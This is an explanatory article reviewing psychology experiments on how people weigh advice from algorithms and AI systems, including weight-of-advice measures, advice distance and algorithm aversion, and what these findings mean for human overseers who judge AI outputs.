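# Why human overseers discount AI advice when it disagrees with them

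## How do experiments measure whether someone discounts advice?

Egocentric discounting is the tendency to give one's own opinion more weight than an equally good opinion from someone else. Psychologists have recorded it since the 1990s in experiments where people answer a question, see another person's answer and then decide whether to change their own. In newer experiments the adviser is often an algorithm or a language model. The tendency has become a concern for AI overseers, the people who judge a system's output and decide whether to accept, correct or reward it. Developers use these judgments to train and test their systems, so an overseer who keeps a mistaken view can penalise a correct output. Experiments also find that some people make the opposite mistake and give up a right answer because a machine contradicts it.

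In *Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind study by Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), online workers judged whether single sentences written by Google's Gemini models were accurate. The workers could search the web, and their individual verdicts were right 75.1% of the time. An AI fact-checker that also searched the web was right 87.7% of the time. If a worker marks a sentence accurate, then learns that the AI marked it inaccurate and knows nothing else, the AI's verdict deserves considerable weight, because across the whole set the AI errs about half as often as a worker does. A worker discounts the AI's advice by moving towards its verdict less than its accuracy warrants.

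A worker who disagrees with the AI may have found a page that settles the matter, so disagreement alone doesn't show discounting. The workers' majority verdicts also scored higher than the AI fact-checker's, 71.3% to 60.5%, on the 280 sentences where the AI had the lowest confidence. To call a response discounting, a researcher has to know what the person thought before the advice, how much they changed their view afterwards, and how much they should have changed it.

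The wider field is scalable oversight, which covers methods meant to let people supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. (Jain and colleagues prefer "amplified oversight", because "scalable" can also mean checking more outputs.) Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, single out two biases that could distort oversight. Confirmation bias is the habit of favouring information that fits what one already believes. Automation bias is the habit of accepting a machine's output without enough attention to evidence against it. In the fact-checking case, the first would seem to favour the worker's own verdict and the second the AI's. But Recchia and colleagues point out that an overseer may start out believing the AI is highly competent, in which case confirmation bias favours the AI too. The direction of an overseer's errors therefore has to be measured, because it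 can't be inferred from knowing which bias is at work.

### The judge-adviser experiment

Most measurements come from judge-adviser experiments, in which a person (the "judge") answers a question, sees advice, and may then revise the answer. *Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence* (Bogert, Schecter and Watson, 2021) reports a typical one. Participants looked at ten photographs of crowds of 15 to 5,000 people, guessed the number of people in each, and rated their confidence. After each guess, they saw a reminder of it and an estimate attributed either to "an algorithm trained on 5000 images" or to the average guess of 5,000 other people. They then guessed again and gave a new confidence rating. The fifth of participants whose final answers were most accurate received a bonus, which gave participants a reason to use good advice.

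In the first two of the three experiments, the advice was always the true count, whether it was labeled as coming from an algorithm or a crowd. This is a common precaution, because if the algorithm's advice had been better than the crowd's, a difference in how people treated the two could have reflected quality rather than source.

The first answer matters most in this design because, without it, a final answer that matches the AI's could have come from the AI or from the person's own thinking. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies of how well people use AI advice and found that 20 of them asked for an answer before showing any advice. But committing to an answer first may change how a person treats the advice, and many overseers at work see the AI's output from the start. A judge-adviser experiment measures how people revise an opinion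 they have already formed, which is only part of what an overseer does.

### Weight of advice

For numerical answers the usual measure is the weight of advice, the share of the gap between first answer and advice that the person closes:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) ÷ (advice − first answer)

The advice distance is the absolute value of the denominator. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) used the measure in a task where participants guessed a man's weight from a photograph. Everyone received the same advice, 163 pounds, and the man weighed 164. *Decline, Adopt, or Compromise* (Himmelstein and Budescu, 2022) illustrates the calculation with a participant who first says 150, sees 163 and settles on 155. The participant has moved 5 pounds out of a possible 13, so the weight on advice is 5/13, or 0.38. The final answer is a blend of 38% advice and 62%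 first answer. Someone who ignores the advice scores 0, someone who settles halfway scores 0.5, and someone who adopts the advice scores 1.

Some answers fall outside that range. A participant who starts at 150, sees 163 and drops to 145 has moved away from the advice and scores −0.38. One who starts at 162 and ends at 164 has moved two pounds when the advice was only one pound away, and scores 2. When the first estimate is close to the advice, small adjustments can produce extreme weights. Logg and colleagues set every value below 0 to 0 and every value above 1 to 1. Bogert and colleagues excluded only weights below −1 or above 2. Neither rule is obviously right, and a reader who compares average weights across studies should check which one the researchers used.

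Average weights can also hide differences in how people respond to advice. Himmelstein and Budescu reanalysed three sets of advice-taking data and found that the weights in each clustered at 0, at 1 and somewhere in between. An average of 0.3 might therefore describe a group in which everyone moves 30% of the way toward the advice, or one in which seven people in ten ignore it and three adopt it completely. A remedy for overseers with one of these habits might do nothing for those with the other. Himmelstein and Budescu therefore model the response in two stages. In their model, people first decide quickly whether to decline, adopt or compromise, and those who compromise then make a more effortful judgment about how far to move.

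### Yes-or-no judgments

Overseers often make binary judgments, such as whether a sentence is accurate, so they can only keep their first verdict or switch. One simple measure is the switch fraction, which *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) defines as the number of switches to the AI's answer divided by the number of initial disagreements. This measure does not account for who was right. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) do so in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* by sorting the disagreements into four outcomes.

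| First answer | AI's advice | What the person does | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Switches to the AI's answer | Follows correct advice |
| Wrong | Right | Keeps the first answer | Under-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Keeps the first answer | Rejects wrong advice |
| Right | Wrong | Switches to the AI's answer | Over-reliance |

Reliance on correct AI advice is the share of cases in the first two rows where the person switches. Correct self-reliance is the share of cases in the last two rows where the person keeps their initial answer. A perfect overseer would score 100% on both.

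Neither rate means much alone, because a person who never listens to the AI scores perfectly on self-reliance. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025), 46 people diagnosed fictitious patients as having a cold, influenza or dengue fever, with help from two AI tools. One tool was trained on balanced data and the other, the biased tool, on data with far too many dengue cases, but the researchers picked cases so that each tool was right half the time. Participants kept their right answers more often with the biased tool (75% of the time, against 58% with the balanced one), but followed its correct advice much less often (12%, against 55%). The first rate alone would misleadingly suggest that they handled the biased tool better.

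In Schemmer and colleagues' experiment, participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, first alone and then with an AI's verdict. Those who saw the verdict without an explanation switched from a wrong answer to the AI's right one 29.6% of the time (reliance on correct advice), and kept a right answer when the AI was wrong 71.9% of the time (correct self-reliance). Schemmer and colleagues take the first figure as a sign of severe under-reliance and the second as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice. The second reading seems doubtful, because people also kept their wrong answers about 70% of the time when the AI was right. They seem to have held on to their first answer about equally often whether the advice was good or bad.

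A low rate also doesn't prove that anyone behaved unreasonably. The researchers score each case using the true answer, which participants did not have. The AI in this experiment was 86% accurate in general, but the researchers chose reviews on which it was right only half the time, and participants working alone were right about 55% of the time. Someone who accepted every piece of advice would have done slightly worse than someone who ignored it all. Under-reliance in the table is a type of error that people can make without any bias against advice.

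### Why only disagreement counts

All of these measures leave out the cases where the person and the AI agree from the start. If the worker and the AI both mark a sentence inaccurate, and the worker's final verdict is "inaccurate", nobody can tell whether the worker used the advice. The weight of advice is also undefined in these cases, because it divides by the advice distance, which is zero. Bogert and colleagues therefore drop such trials.

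Including those cases can badly distort the measurement. On Jain and colleagues' figures, if a worker and the AI made mistakes independently, both would be right on about 66% of sentences and both wrong on about 3%. The worker's verdicts would then match the AI's about 69% of the time, even if the worker had never seen them. A company that tracked how often its overseers "agree with the AI" could mistake that rate for healthy trust when the overseers had not relied on the AI at all.

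Researchers disagree about what counts as over-reliance. Raees and Papangelis found an older scheme in 10 of their 22 studies that counts a person as over-reliant if they start with a wrong answer, see equally wrong advice and keep their answer. Schemmer and colleagues exclude this case, reasoning that the AI only confirmed a mistake the person had already made. Two studies can therefore report different amounts of over-reliance from the same behaviour.

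Leaving out cases where the advice agrees with a person's first answer loses some information. Agreement may make the person more confident in that answer, and an overseer's confidence can matter as much as their answer. This is one reason experimenters often ask for a confidence rating before and after the advice.

### How much weight does advice deserve?

Saying that someone gave advice too little weight requires a figure for the right weight. For numerical estimates there is a simple one. Bednarik and Schultze (2015), in *The effectiveness of imperfect weighting in advice taking*, derive it from the assumption that judge and adviser make independent errors that follow a normal distribution around the true value, so that neither tends to guess too high or too low. Write σ_J for the typical size (the standard deviation) of the judge's errors, σ_A for that of the adviser's, and w for the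 weight on the advice. The squared spread, or variance, of the errors in the final answer is then

(1 − w)² σ_J² + w² σ_A²

Raising w shrinks the judge's contribution to the error and enlarges the adviser's. The total is smallest where the two effects balance, at

best w = σ_J² ÷ (σ_J² + σ_A²)

If the judge and adviser are equally accurate, the judge should therefore average the two estimates. If the judge's errors have a spread of 10 and the adviser's a spread of 5, the best weight on the advice is 10² ÷ (10² + 5²), or 0.80. The table gives the error that remains at this and other weights.

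| Weight on the advice | Spread of errors in the final answer |
|---|---|
| 0 (ignore it) | 10.0 |
| 0.30 | 7.2 |
| 0.50 | 5.6 |
| 0.80 (best) | 4.5 |
| 1 (adopt it) | 5.0 |

A weight of 0.30, about the level that advice-taking experiments commonly report, is better than ignoring the advice but misses about half of the possible gain. With an adviser this much better, adopting the advice completely works nearly as well as using the ideal weight, while keeping one's own answer works much worse.

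Logg and colleagues ran a test with a clear benchmark of this kind. They told some participants that the advice came from an algorithm that drew on the estimates of 314 people. By the formula, the average of 314 independent guesses, each as good as the participant's own, should get a weight of 314/315, or almost 1. Participants gave it 0.34. Others, who believed that the advice came from one randomly chosen person, gave it 0.24 when the right weight was 0.5. Participants therefore gave the algorithm more weight than the single person, but underweighted it by a larger amount.

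A shortfall like this does not show why the person gave the advice too little weight. The formula needs the two error sizes, and a judge has to guess them. Bednarik and Schultze work out the effect of a wrong guess. In the example above, the judge's error variance is four times the adviser's, whereas a weight of 0.30 would be right for a judge whose error variance was less than half the adviser's. A judge who settles on 0.30 may therefore be combining the two answers sensibly but misjudging the ratio of the error variances by a factor of about nine.

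The benchmark can also rise or fall when its assumptions fail. If the adviser in the example also guesses 10 units too high on average, and the judge can't know this, the best weight falls from 0.80 to 0.44. If the adviser is unbiased but the two tend to make the same mistakes, with a correlation of 0.5 between their errors, the judge's answer adds nothing to the adviser's and the best weight rises to 1. An overseer who has read the same unreliable sources as the AI may be in that position, with less reason to trust their own first answer than the simple formula implies.

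## Does advice lose weight as it moves away from a person's own view?

People who revise an estimate after seeing advice usually stay closer to their first answer than to the advice. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 346 results from 129 datasets, with 17,296 participants. On average, people moved 37% of the way from their first answer to the advice when the adviser's description gave no hint of quality, 32% when it suggested poor advice, and 48% when it suggested good advice. Single experiments often report smaller shifts, such as the 20% to 30% that Nigel Harvey and Ilan Fischer found in 1997.

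The average weights given to neutral and good advisers are both below 0.5, the weight an equally accurate adviser deserves, which is the evidence for egocentric discounting. People don't seem to discount advice only because they don't know how good the adviser is. *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making* reports discounting for every type of adviser it covered, even though participants got feedback after each trial and, in one experiment, were explicitly told about their own and the adviser's attributes.

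Some recent experiments with AI advice have found higher weights. In *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026), investors choosing a pension portfolio gave an AI's recommendation an average weight of 0.41, or 0.51 excluding the 77 people who changed nothing. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), forecasters gave two AI advisers weights of 0.65 and 0.55, with wide margins of error (0.42 to 0.79 and 0.36 to 0.70).

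The average weight people give to advice combines cases where the advice nearly matches their own answer with cases where it flatly contradicts it. To find out whether disagreement itself makes people discount advice, researchers have to vary the advice distance, which is how far the advice is from the person's own answer.

### Near and far advice

Most later work starts from the experiments in Yaniv's *Receiving Other People's Advice* (2004). In the first, 30 students guessed the dates of 15 historical events, such as the opening of the Suez Canal. For each event, they then saw one randomly chosen guess from another student and could revise their own. They earned a small bonus for each final answer with a below-average error.

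The students gave the advice an average weight of 0.27, even though the advisers were slightly more accurate than they were (an average error of 50 years, against 56). All but two of the 30 students had an average weight below 0.5. But this discounting made their estimates only slightly less accurate. Yaniv calculated from the true dates that the best weight would have averaged 0.44. Raising the weight by 0.17 on every question would have cut the remaining error by only 3% to 6%, a gain too small to be statistically reliable. The students had already got most of the benefit by giving the advice some weight, which reduced their average error from 56 years to 45.

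Yaniv then varied the distance. In the second experiment, with 48 students, the computer sorted 120 real guesses by how far they lay from the student's own. It then showed the guess that was 20%, 55% or 90% of the way down the list. The advice was on average 24, 50 or 94 years away. In the third experiment, with 76 students, the computer made up the advice by adding or subtracting roughly 18, 43 or 72 years from the student's own guess. Yaniv split each group in half by the accuracy of the first guesses and found these average weights:

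| Experiment | Participants | Near advice | Intermediate advice | Far advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second (real guesses) | More knowledgeable | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.17 |
| Second (real guesses) | Less knowledgeable | 0.44 | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| Third (made-up advice) | More knowledgeable | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.23 |
| Third (made-up advice) | Less knowledgeable | 0.38 | 0.34 | 0.30 |

The more knowledgeable students gave advice less weight the further it lay from their own answer. The less knowledgeable students did so only in the third experiment. In the second, they gave distant advice about half the weight. This matters for oversight because developers tend to want knowledgeable overseers, and in these experiments the more knowledgeable people discounted distant advice most consistently.

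In the third experiment, half of the advice pointed towards the true date and half pointed away from it. The more knowledgeable students had some sense of which advice to trust. When advice was far from their own estimates, they gave it a weight of 0.27 if it pointed towards the truth and 0.18 if it pointed away. But they still gave helpful advice less weight when it was far from their estimates (0.27) than when it was near (0.33).

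### Several advisers at once

When several advisers disagree with one another, a person can discount those furthest from their own view by ignoring them. Yaniv and Milyavsky (2007), in *Using Advice from Multiple Sources to Revise and Improve Judgments*, gave 170 students two, four or eight other people's guesses about historical dates, then checked which simple rule came closest to the students' final answers. The rules included averaging every opinion, taking the median, and "egocentric trimming", which means dropping the one or two opinions furthest from one's own and averaging the rest.

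Egocentric trimming fitted best when there were four or eight advisers, and the median fitted best when there were two. But the students kept their first answer in 38% to 40% of cases, although it was exactly right less than 5% of the time. With eight advisers, the students better described by trimming did not significantly outnumber those better described by the simpler rule of never changing one's answer. This weakens the evidence for trimming, because some students may have been dropping distant opinions while others ignored all the advice.

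Trimming also wasn't the main reason the students were less accurate than they could have been. With eight advisers, their final answers were off by 48 years on average. Strict egocentric trimming would have cut the error to about 40 years, about the same as averaging all nine opinions (41 years), and taking the median would have cut it to 37. The students would therefore have done better by applying almost any of these rules consistently.

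A second experiment compared near and far advice more directly. Each of 75 students saw two made-up opinions, one three times as far from the student's own guess as the other. In their final answers, the students gave an average weight of 0.49 to their own guess, 0.37 to the near opinion and 0.16 to the far one. The exact weights are unstable because the guess and the two opinions are closely correlated, but other analyses also showed that the more knowledgeable students favoured the near opinion over the far one.

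### Very near advice also gets little weight

Yaniv could not tell from his three categories how people treat advice that almost matches their own answer, because even the "near" advice was usually more than a decade away. *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization* (Schultze, Rakotoarisoa and Schulz-Hardt, 2015) addressed this with six experiments and 344 participants. People estimated flight distances between European capitals, the calories in foods or the dates of events in German history. A computer then generated advice from each person's estimate. In most of the experiments, it raised or lowered the estimate by a set percentage, from 5% up to 75% or 150%.

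In all six experiments, the weight rose steeply at first and then levelled off. In the combined data, it peaked when the advice was about 64% away from the first answer. The table gives approximate figures for a person whose first answer is 1,000 km, based on the curve that Schultze and colleagues fitted to the combined data.

| Advice | Weight of advice | Movement towards the advice |
|---|---|---|
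| 1,050 km | 0.15 | 8 km |
| 1,200 km | 0.27 | 54 km |
| 1,640 km | 0.32 | 205 km |
| 2,500 km | 0.27 | 405 km |

The low weight at the top of the table comes mostly from people who kept their first answer. In the first experiment, participants did this about 80% of the time when the advice was only 5% away. At larger distances, participants kept their answer roughly 20% to 40% of the time, depending on the experiment and the adviser's supposed skill. Schultze and colleagues suggest that people treat a very close answer as the same as their own and see no reason to adjust. Ignoring such advice rarely does much harm, because following it would gain them little.

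The decline in weight past the peak is much less certain. It was statistically significant in three of the six experiments, but not in the combined data. One of the experiments without a significant decline used historical dates, many different advisers and a bonus scheme like Yaniv's, so those features of his method don't explain the difference in results.

Absolute movement showed a clearer pattern. People moved more kilometres, calories or years the further away the advice was, and this movement did not shrink at the greatest distances in any of the experiments. The same was true in Yaniv's own results, where the more knowledgeable students in his third experiment gave far advice less weight but still moved furthest towards it. Multiplying the weights by the distances gives movements of about 5 years towards near advice, 12 towards intermediate advice and 17 towards far advice.

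Advice close to people's own answers also made them more confident in their answers, an effect that the weight of advice doesn't measure. This gain shrank as the distance grew, and in the first experiment it disappeared once the advice was 35% to 40% away. But the computer had derived the advice from the participant's own answer, so a close match was no evidence that the answer was right. An overseer could likewise become too confident when an AI that shares their faulty sources agrees with them.

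### When an AI contradicts a strong belief

When an AI gives a yes-or-no verdict rather than an estimate such as a date, the size of the disagreement depends on how strongly the person already believes the opposite. Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) studied this with 377 people in the United States in *Learning from an Unknown DGP* ("DGP" stands for data-generating process, here whatever produces the AI's advice). Each participant looked at 160 photographs of faces and used a slider to estimate the probability that the person was over 21 when the picture was taken. An "AI Assistant" then displayed "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and the participant could adjust the slider. This produced 60,252 pairs of first and final beliefs.

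The AI was right about 76% of the faces. Participants' first beliefs were on the correct side of 50% about 62% of the time, and their final beliefs were 66% of the time. They therefore gained less than a third of what they would have gained by always siding with the AI. Half of the participants learned how accurate the AI was, but this barely changed how they used it.

| First belief that the person is over 21 | AI's advice | Average change in belief |
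|---|---|---|
| 90% or more | Over 21 | 0.008 |
| 40% to 50% | Over 21 | 0.080 |
| 10% or less | Over 21 | 0.292 (from 0.025 to 0.318) |
| 50% to 60% | Under 21 | 0.078 |
| 90% or more | Under 21 | 0.200 (from 0.976 to 0.776) |

People hardly changed their views when the AI confirmed a strong belief, though someone already at 0.97 could rise by only 0.03. They changed their views most when it contradicted a strong belief, and much less when they were unsure, even though they then had less conviction to overcome.

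In 79% of cases the final belief was identical to the first, and 32 participants never changed an answer. An average change of 0.292 may therefore combine many people who didn't change their belief with some who switched to the opposite one. Some people may also have been correcting careless first answers. First answers took a median of four seconds, and a contradiction would give people a reason to check them.

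Judged by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, participants overreacted when the AI contradicted a firm belief and underreacted when they were unsure. The AI displayed "Over 21" for 82.5% of people who were over 21 and 30% of those who were under, so this advice was 2.75 times as likely to appear if the person was over 21. Bayes' rule would then raise a 0.025 probability that someone was over 21 to about 0.07, and a 0.45 probability to about 0.69. Participants instead moved from 0.025 to 0.32 and from 0.45 to about 0.53.

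But the standard assumes that the AI's mistakes were independent of the participant's, and that someone who reported a probability of 2.5% was wrong only 2.5% of the time. The second assumption is doubtful because participants' first beliefs were so often on the wrong side. People who claimed near-certainty may have been right to defer to the AI.

### Distance moved and share of the gap

Kovach and colleagues report how far people moved, while Yaniv reports what share of the distance to the advice they covered. Both results can therefore be right, even though they seem to contradict each other. In an invented example, an AI answers "yes" to two people. One raises their probability of "yes" from 0.05 to 0.20, and the other from 0.50 to 0.60. If the AI's "yes" means a probability of 1, the first person moved 0.15 and covered 16% of the distance, while the second moved 0.10 and covered 20%.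 The person who disagreed more strongly moved further but gave the advice less weight by Yaniv's measure.

But the actual data don't follow this example. If we treat the AI's advice as a claim of certainty, participants with strong contrary beliefs closed about 30% of the gap after "Over 21" and 20% after "Under 21", while those near the middle closed about 14%. People with strong contrary beliefs moved more on both measures.

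But "More likely Over 21" doesn't claim certainty or state a probability. If participants took it to mean a probability of 0.55, those who started at 0.025 closed 56% of the gap on average, and those who started at 0.45 closed 80%. If they took it to mean more than about 0.61, those who started at 0.025 closed the larger share. When the advice is only a label, the weight of advice therefore can't show whether people discount more distant advice more heavily, because the result depends on what probability they took the label to mean.

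Under a simple rule from Kovach and colleagues' paper, a person whose belief already fits the AI's advice keeps that belief, and everyone else moves a fixed fraction of the way to 50%. Among those who disagree with the AI, whoever starts furthest from 50% therefore moves most. With the fraction set at 56%, the rule captured 91% of the predictable variation in final beliefs across the whole group, while an adjusted version of Bayes' rule captured 42%. But no single rule described everybody. When Kovach and colleagues compared three rules person by person, each fitted best for between 28% and 38% of participants.

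The kind of advice may also partly explain why these results differ from Yaniv's. A guess 94 years from a person's own is a bolder claim than one 24 years away, and can look absurd. In the face experiment, everyone saw one of the same two mild statements, however strongly they disagreed with it. Kovach and colleagues' results therefore don't show how people would treat an AI whose answer seemed absurd to them.

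People can also move towards advice while thinking less of it. In *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), participants whose rankings differed more from an AI's moved further towards the AI's ranking (a correlation of 0.40) but judged its advice to be less right (a correlation of −0.23). The first correlation arises partly because people who start further away have more room to move. The second suggests that disagreement can lower people's opinion of an adviser even when they go on to use its advice.

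People therefore "discount disagreement" in the sense that they tend to give their own answer too much weight when an adviser of equal or greater skill disagrees with them. But larger disagreements generally moved people further in these experiments, so the phrase is wrong if it means that they move people less. The evidence is mixed on whether people move a smaller share of the way toward the advice as it gets more distant. Yaniv's more knowledgeable students did, but Schultze and colleagues found only a shallow and inconsistent decline. Much of the advice was also generated from the participants' own answers, so these experiments can't show how much weight a real adviser's distant answer would have deserved.

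An overseer who has to accept or reject an output changes their verdict only if their belief crosses the line between the two, and neither measure quite captures that. In the face experiment, participants who started at 0.45 and saw "Over 21" rose to about 0.53 on average, which would have changed their verdict. Those who started at 0.025 moved more than three times as far, to 0.318, but would still have answered "under 21". From the verdicts alone, the second group would seem to have ignored the AI.

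## Is an AI's disagreement treated worse than a person's?

An overseer who gives an AI's answer too little weight may be treating it no worse than a colleague's, because people also underweight advice from other humans, a tendency called egocentric discounting. To find out whether people discount advice more when it comes from an AI, researchers have to compare an AI adviser with a human one. Many experiments instead compare the AI with the participant's own judgment, so they can't separate distrust of machines from attachment to one's own opinion.

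Logg and colleagues made both comparisons in an experiment with 403 people, who had to estimate where a US state ranked by its number of departing airline passengers and could earn a bonus for accuracy. Before estimating, one group chose whether their bonus would depend on their own estimate or a statistical model's. The other group chose between the model's estimate and another participant's. People chose the model over another participant 88% of the time, but over themselves only 66% of the time. Both groups had about the same confidence in the model (3.80 and 3.72 on a five-point scale). But people had more confidence in their own estimate (2.86) than in another participant's (2.53), even though they had not yet made an estimate to defend.

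### The same advice under two labels

The cleanest test is to give everyone identical advice and change only its stated source, as Bogert and colleagues did, so that differences in the advice's quality can't explain the result.

In the task of guessing a man's weight, Logg and colleagues could do this without deceiving anyone, because averaging other people's guesses is itself a simple algorithm. Some participants read that 163 pounds was the average estimate of people in an earlier experiment. Others read that an algorithm had calculated it from such people's estimates. Further tests changed the task or the wording, with these average weights of advice:

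| Task | Participants | Human label | Algorithm label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess a man's weight (advice from a group) | 202 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Guess a man's weight (advice from one person) | 102 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| Predict songs' positions in the pop charts | 215 | 0.21 | 0.37 |
| Predict how attractive one stranger would find another | 286 | 0.26 | 0.38 |

In all four tests, participants gave the same advice more weight when it was labeled as coming from an algorithm rather than a person, a pattern that Logg and colleagues call algorithm appreciation. When 119 researchers, recruited mainly through a mailing list on judgment and decision making, predicted the result of the attraction task, on average they expected participants to give more weight to the advice labeled as human. Even with the algorithm label, though, participants gave the advice far less than the weight of almost 1 that an average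 of 48 or more people's guesses deserves.

Bogert and colleagues found the same preference in their crowd-counting experiments, and it grew with difficulty. In the first experiment, labeling advice as coming from an algorithm added about 0.11 to its weight on easy photographs and about 0.14 on hard ones. In the second, where each participant saw advice under both labels, participants reliably gave more weight to the algorithm's advice only on the hard photographs. If this held for oversight, people would be most willing to listen to an AI on hard questions, where they most need help.

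Other evidence on difficulty is less encouraging. Logg and colleagues found no link between how hard people thought the weight-guessing task was and how much advice they took. *Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support* describes two experiments in which people took longer to evaluate advice from an AI than from a person. In one, they also agreed with the AI less on difficult cases. The researchers fitted a model in which people gather evidence until they have enough to decide. It showed that people needed more evidence to either accept or reject the AI's advice than a person's, which looks more like caution than hostility.

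Even when the advice is identical, people can use its label to judge how good it is likely to be. Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou tested this with 436 people and four tasks in *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?* (2021). They told everyone that the adviser was 80% accurate, then recorded how often people noticeably changed their answers.

| Task | Answers changed, human label | Answers changed, AI label | Who participants expected to do better |
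|---|---|---|---|
| Date a painting | 46% | 52% | AI (67% of participants) |
| Identify a city from a photograph | 48% | 55% | AI (65%) |
| Judge whether someone earns $50,000 or more | 42% | 48% | AI (67%) |
| Detect sarcasm | 40% | 34% | Human (79%) |

People listened more often to whichever adviser they expected to be better at the task. Once they decided to change an answer, they changed it by about the same amount whether the advice was labelled as human or AI. The label seems to affect mainly whether people use advice at all, which is the first stage in Himmelstein and Budescu's model. An overseer who thinks a task needs human understanding may therefore dismiss an objection from an AI that they would have considered from a person.

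### Experts discounted both kinds of adviser

Most of these participants were online workers or students. Logg and colleagues also recruited 70 US national security professionals and compared them with 301 online workers. Both groups guessed the man's weight and forecast whether Tesla would deliver more than 80,000 battery-powered cars in 2016, whether a Western government would impose sanctions over a cyber attack, and whether Britain would formally begin leaving the EU by mid-2017.

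The online workers gave more weight to the algorithm than to human advisers. The professionals gave little weight to either, so their resistance wasn't specific to machines. It also seems to have made their forecasts less accurate. The two groups forecast about equally well with advice labeled as human, but the professionals did worse than the online workers with advice labeled as an algorithm's.

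The evidence that discounting the advice made the professionals' forecasts less accurate is thin, because it comes from only three events. For one of them, the advice gave sanctions a 12% chance and sanctions followed, so a forecaster would have done better to ignore it. The two groups also differed in more than expertise, since 67 of the 70 professionals were men, compared with about half of the online workers. The finding that experts take less advice of any kind has more support, because it fits Yaniv's result that more knowledgeable students gave less weight to advice far from their own estimates.

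### What changes once people have seen an algorithm fail

In all of these tests, people judged the advice without having seen the adviser make a mistake. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) studied what happens after people see one. In their first study, 361 people played the part of admissions officers and predicted how well business students had done compared with their classmates. A statistical model made the same predictions from the same data. Some participants first saw how accurate the model had been on 15 students, some saw how accurate they had been themselves, some saw both and some saw neither. They then chose whether their bonus would depend on the model's predictions or their own for ten more students.

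Participants who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it. Average confidence in the model was 2.49 out of 5 among people who had seen only its results, compared with 3.04 among those who had seen no results. People who had seen only their own results rated their confidence in themselves at 2.47, compared with 2.70 among those who had seen no results, but this difference was not statistically significant. Yet the model was more accurate than the participants who saw both sets of results. Its forecasts were off by 23 percentile points on average, and theirs by 27.

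Some loss of confidence was reasonable, since a model that misses by 23 points may well be worse than people expected. Choosing a forecaster that did worse is harder to justify. Across the five studies, 83% of the people who saw both records saw the model outperform the human. In three of the four studies that allowed the comparison, even these people were significantly less likely to choose the model than people who had not seen its results.

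The last study, with 354 people, replaced the participant's own forecasts with another person's and found the same effect, so attachment to one's own opinion can't fully explain it. People do seem to forgive a human forecaster more easily than an algorithm, and this is the part of algorithm aversion specific to machines. *Trust Formation, Error Impact, and Repair in Human–AI Financial Advisory* attributes this to people expecting machines to be perfect, which makes one error look like a basic defect.

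In the 2015 paper by Dietvorst and colleagues, participants who had seen no results either preferred the model or were indifferent, as Logg and colleagues point out. Later writers still often cite the paper as evidence that people distrust algorithms in general. The two papers measure different things. Dietvorst and colleagues' participants who had seen results knew the true answers, and so knew that the model had made mistakes, when they chose a forecaster for future cases. In a judge-adviser experiment, people usually see only that the advice differs from their own answer.

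Overseers often know that an AI disagrees with them but not which of them is right. If they assume the AI is wrong, they may lose confidence in it even when it has made no mistake, much as Dietvorst and colleagues' participants lost confidence in an algorithm after seeing it err.

Bogert and colleagues tested a case between these two in their third experiment, where half of the advice was double the true count. Such advice would often have been far from a participant's own guess, so it could have looked wrong. This bad advice got about 11 percentage points less weight than good advice when it was labelled as coming from a crowd, and over 14 points less when it was labelled as coming from an algorithm. People therefore penalised the algorithm slightly more for bad advice, which reduced its overall advantage but didn't reverse it.

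### When an AI says that someone is lying

People's response to advice may depend on what it implies as well as who gives it. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025) asked 373 people to judge whether written accounts of events such as car accidents and operations were truthful. Participants saw verdicts from a fictitious AI on a scale from −50 (confident that the writer was lying) to +50 (confident that the account was true), and answered on the same scale. One group was told that the AI was 89% accurate, and the other that it was 54% accurate.

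When the AI rated an account as a lie, participants' answers were on average 19 points closer to the truthful end of the scale than the AI's, but when it rated an account as true, their answers were only 5 points closer to the lying end. Participants also departed further from the AI's lie ratings when it was more confident in them, while their departures from its truthful ratings did not vary reliably with its confidence.

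Departing from the accurate AI made people worse at the task. Loconte and colleagues measured how well the answers separated true accounts from lies, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The 89% accurate AI scored 0.90, and the people who used it scored 0.76. The people who used the 54% accurate AI scored 0.57, not significantly better than the AI's 0.54.

Loconte and colleagues suggest that people normally assume others are honest and are wary of the social consequences of a false accusation. Overconfidence may also have contributed, because people who thought they were better than the AI at spotting lies departed further from its verdicts, though the correlation was modest (0.34).

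No participants saw the same verdicts under a human label, so the experiment can't show that people resist accusations because they come from a machine. It also didn't record what people thought before they saw the AI's verdict. If most participants began by mildly believing the writer, ordinary discounting could produce much of the pattern. Someone who ignored the AI and always answered +15 would be 60 points from a verdict of −45 but only 30 from one of +45. Confident accusations would then seem to provoke special resistance only because they were further from what most participants already believed.

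Either explanation would matter for an overseer who uses one AI to check another's work. The overseer might resist a correct warning that an output is deceptive more than a false assurance that it is honest, whoever gives the warning.

### Do the older results hold for current language models?

The first label experiments with chatbots are now mainly of historical interest. Zhang (2023), in *Taking Advice from ChatGPT*, gave 118 students answers from GPT-3.5, labeled as from either an "AI chatbot" or an "expert". The students gave the advice less than half the weight it deserved, and the label made no significant difference. Fu and Hanaki (2024), in *Do people rely on ChatGPT more than their peers*, found that students trying to identify AI-written news gave more weight to GPT-4's advice than to advice from other students. But GPT-4's advice was also better, so the source alone may not explain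 the difference.

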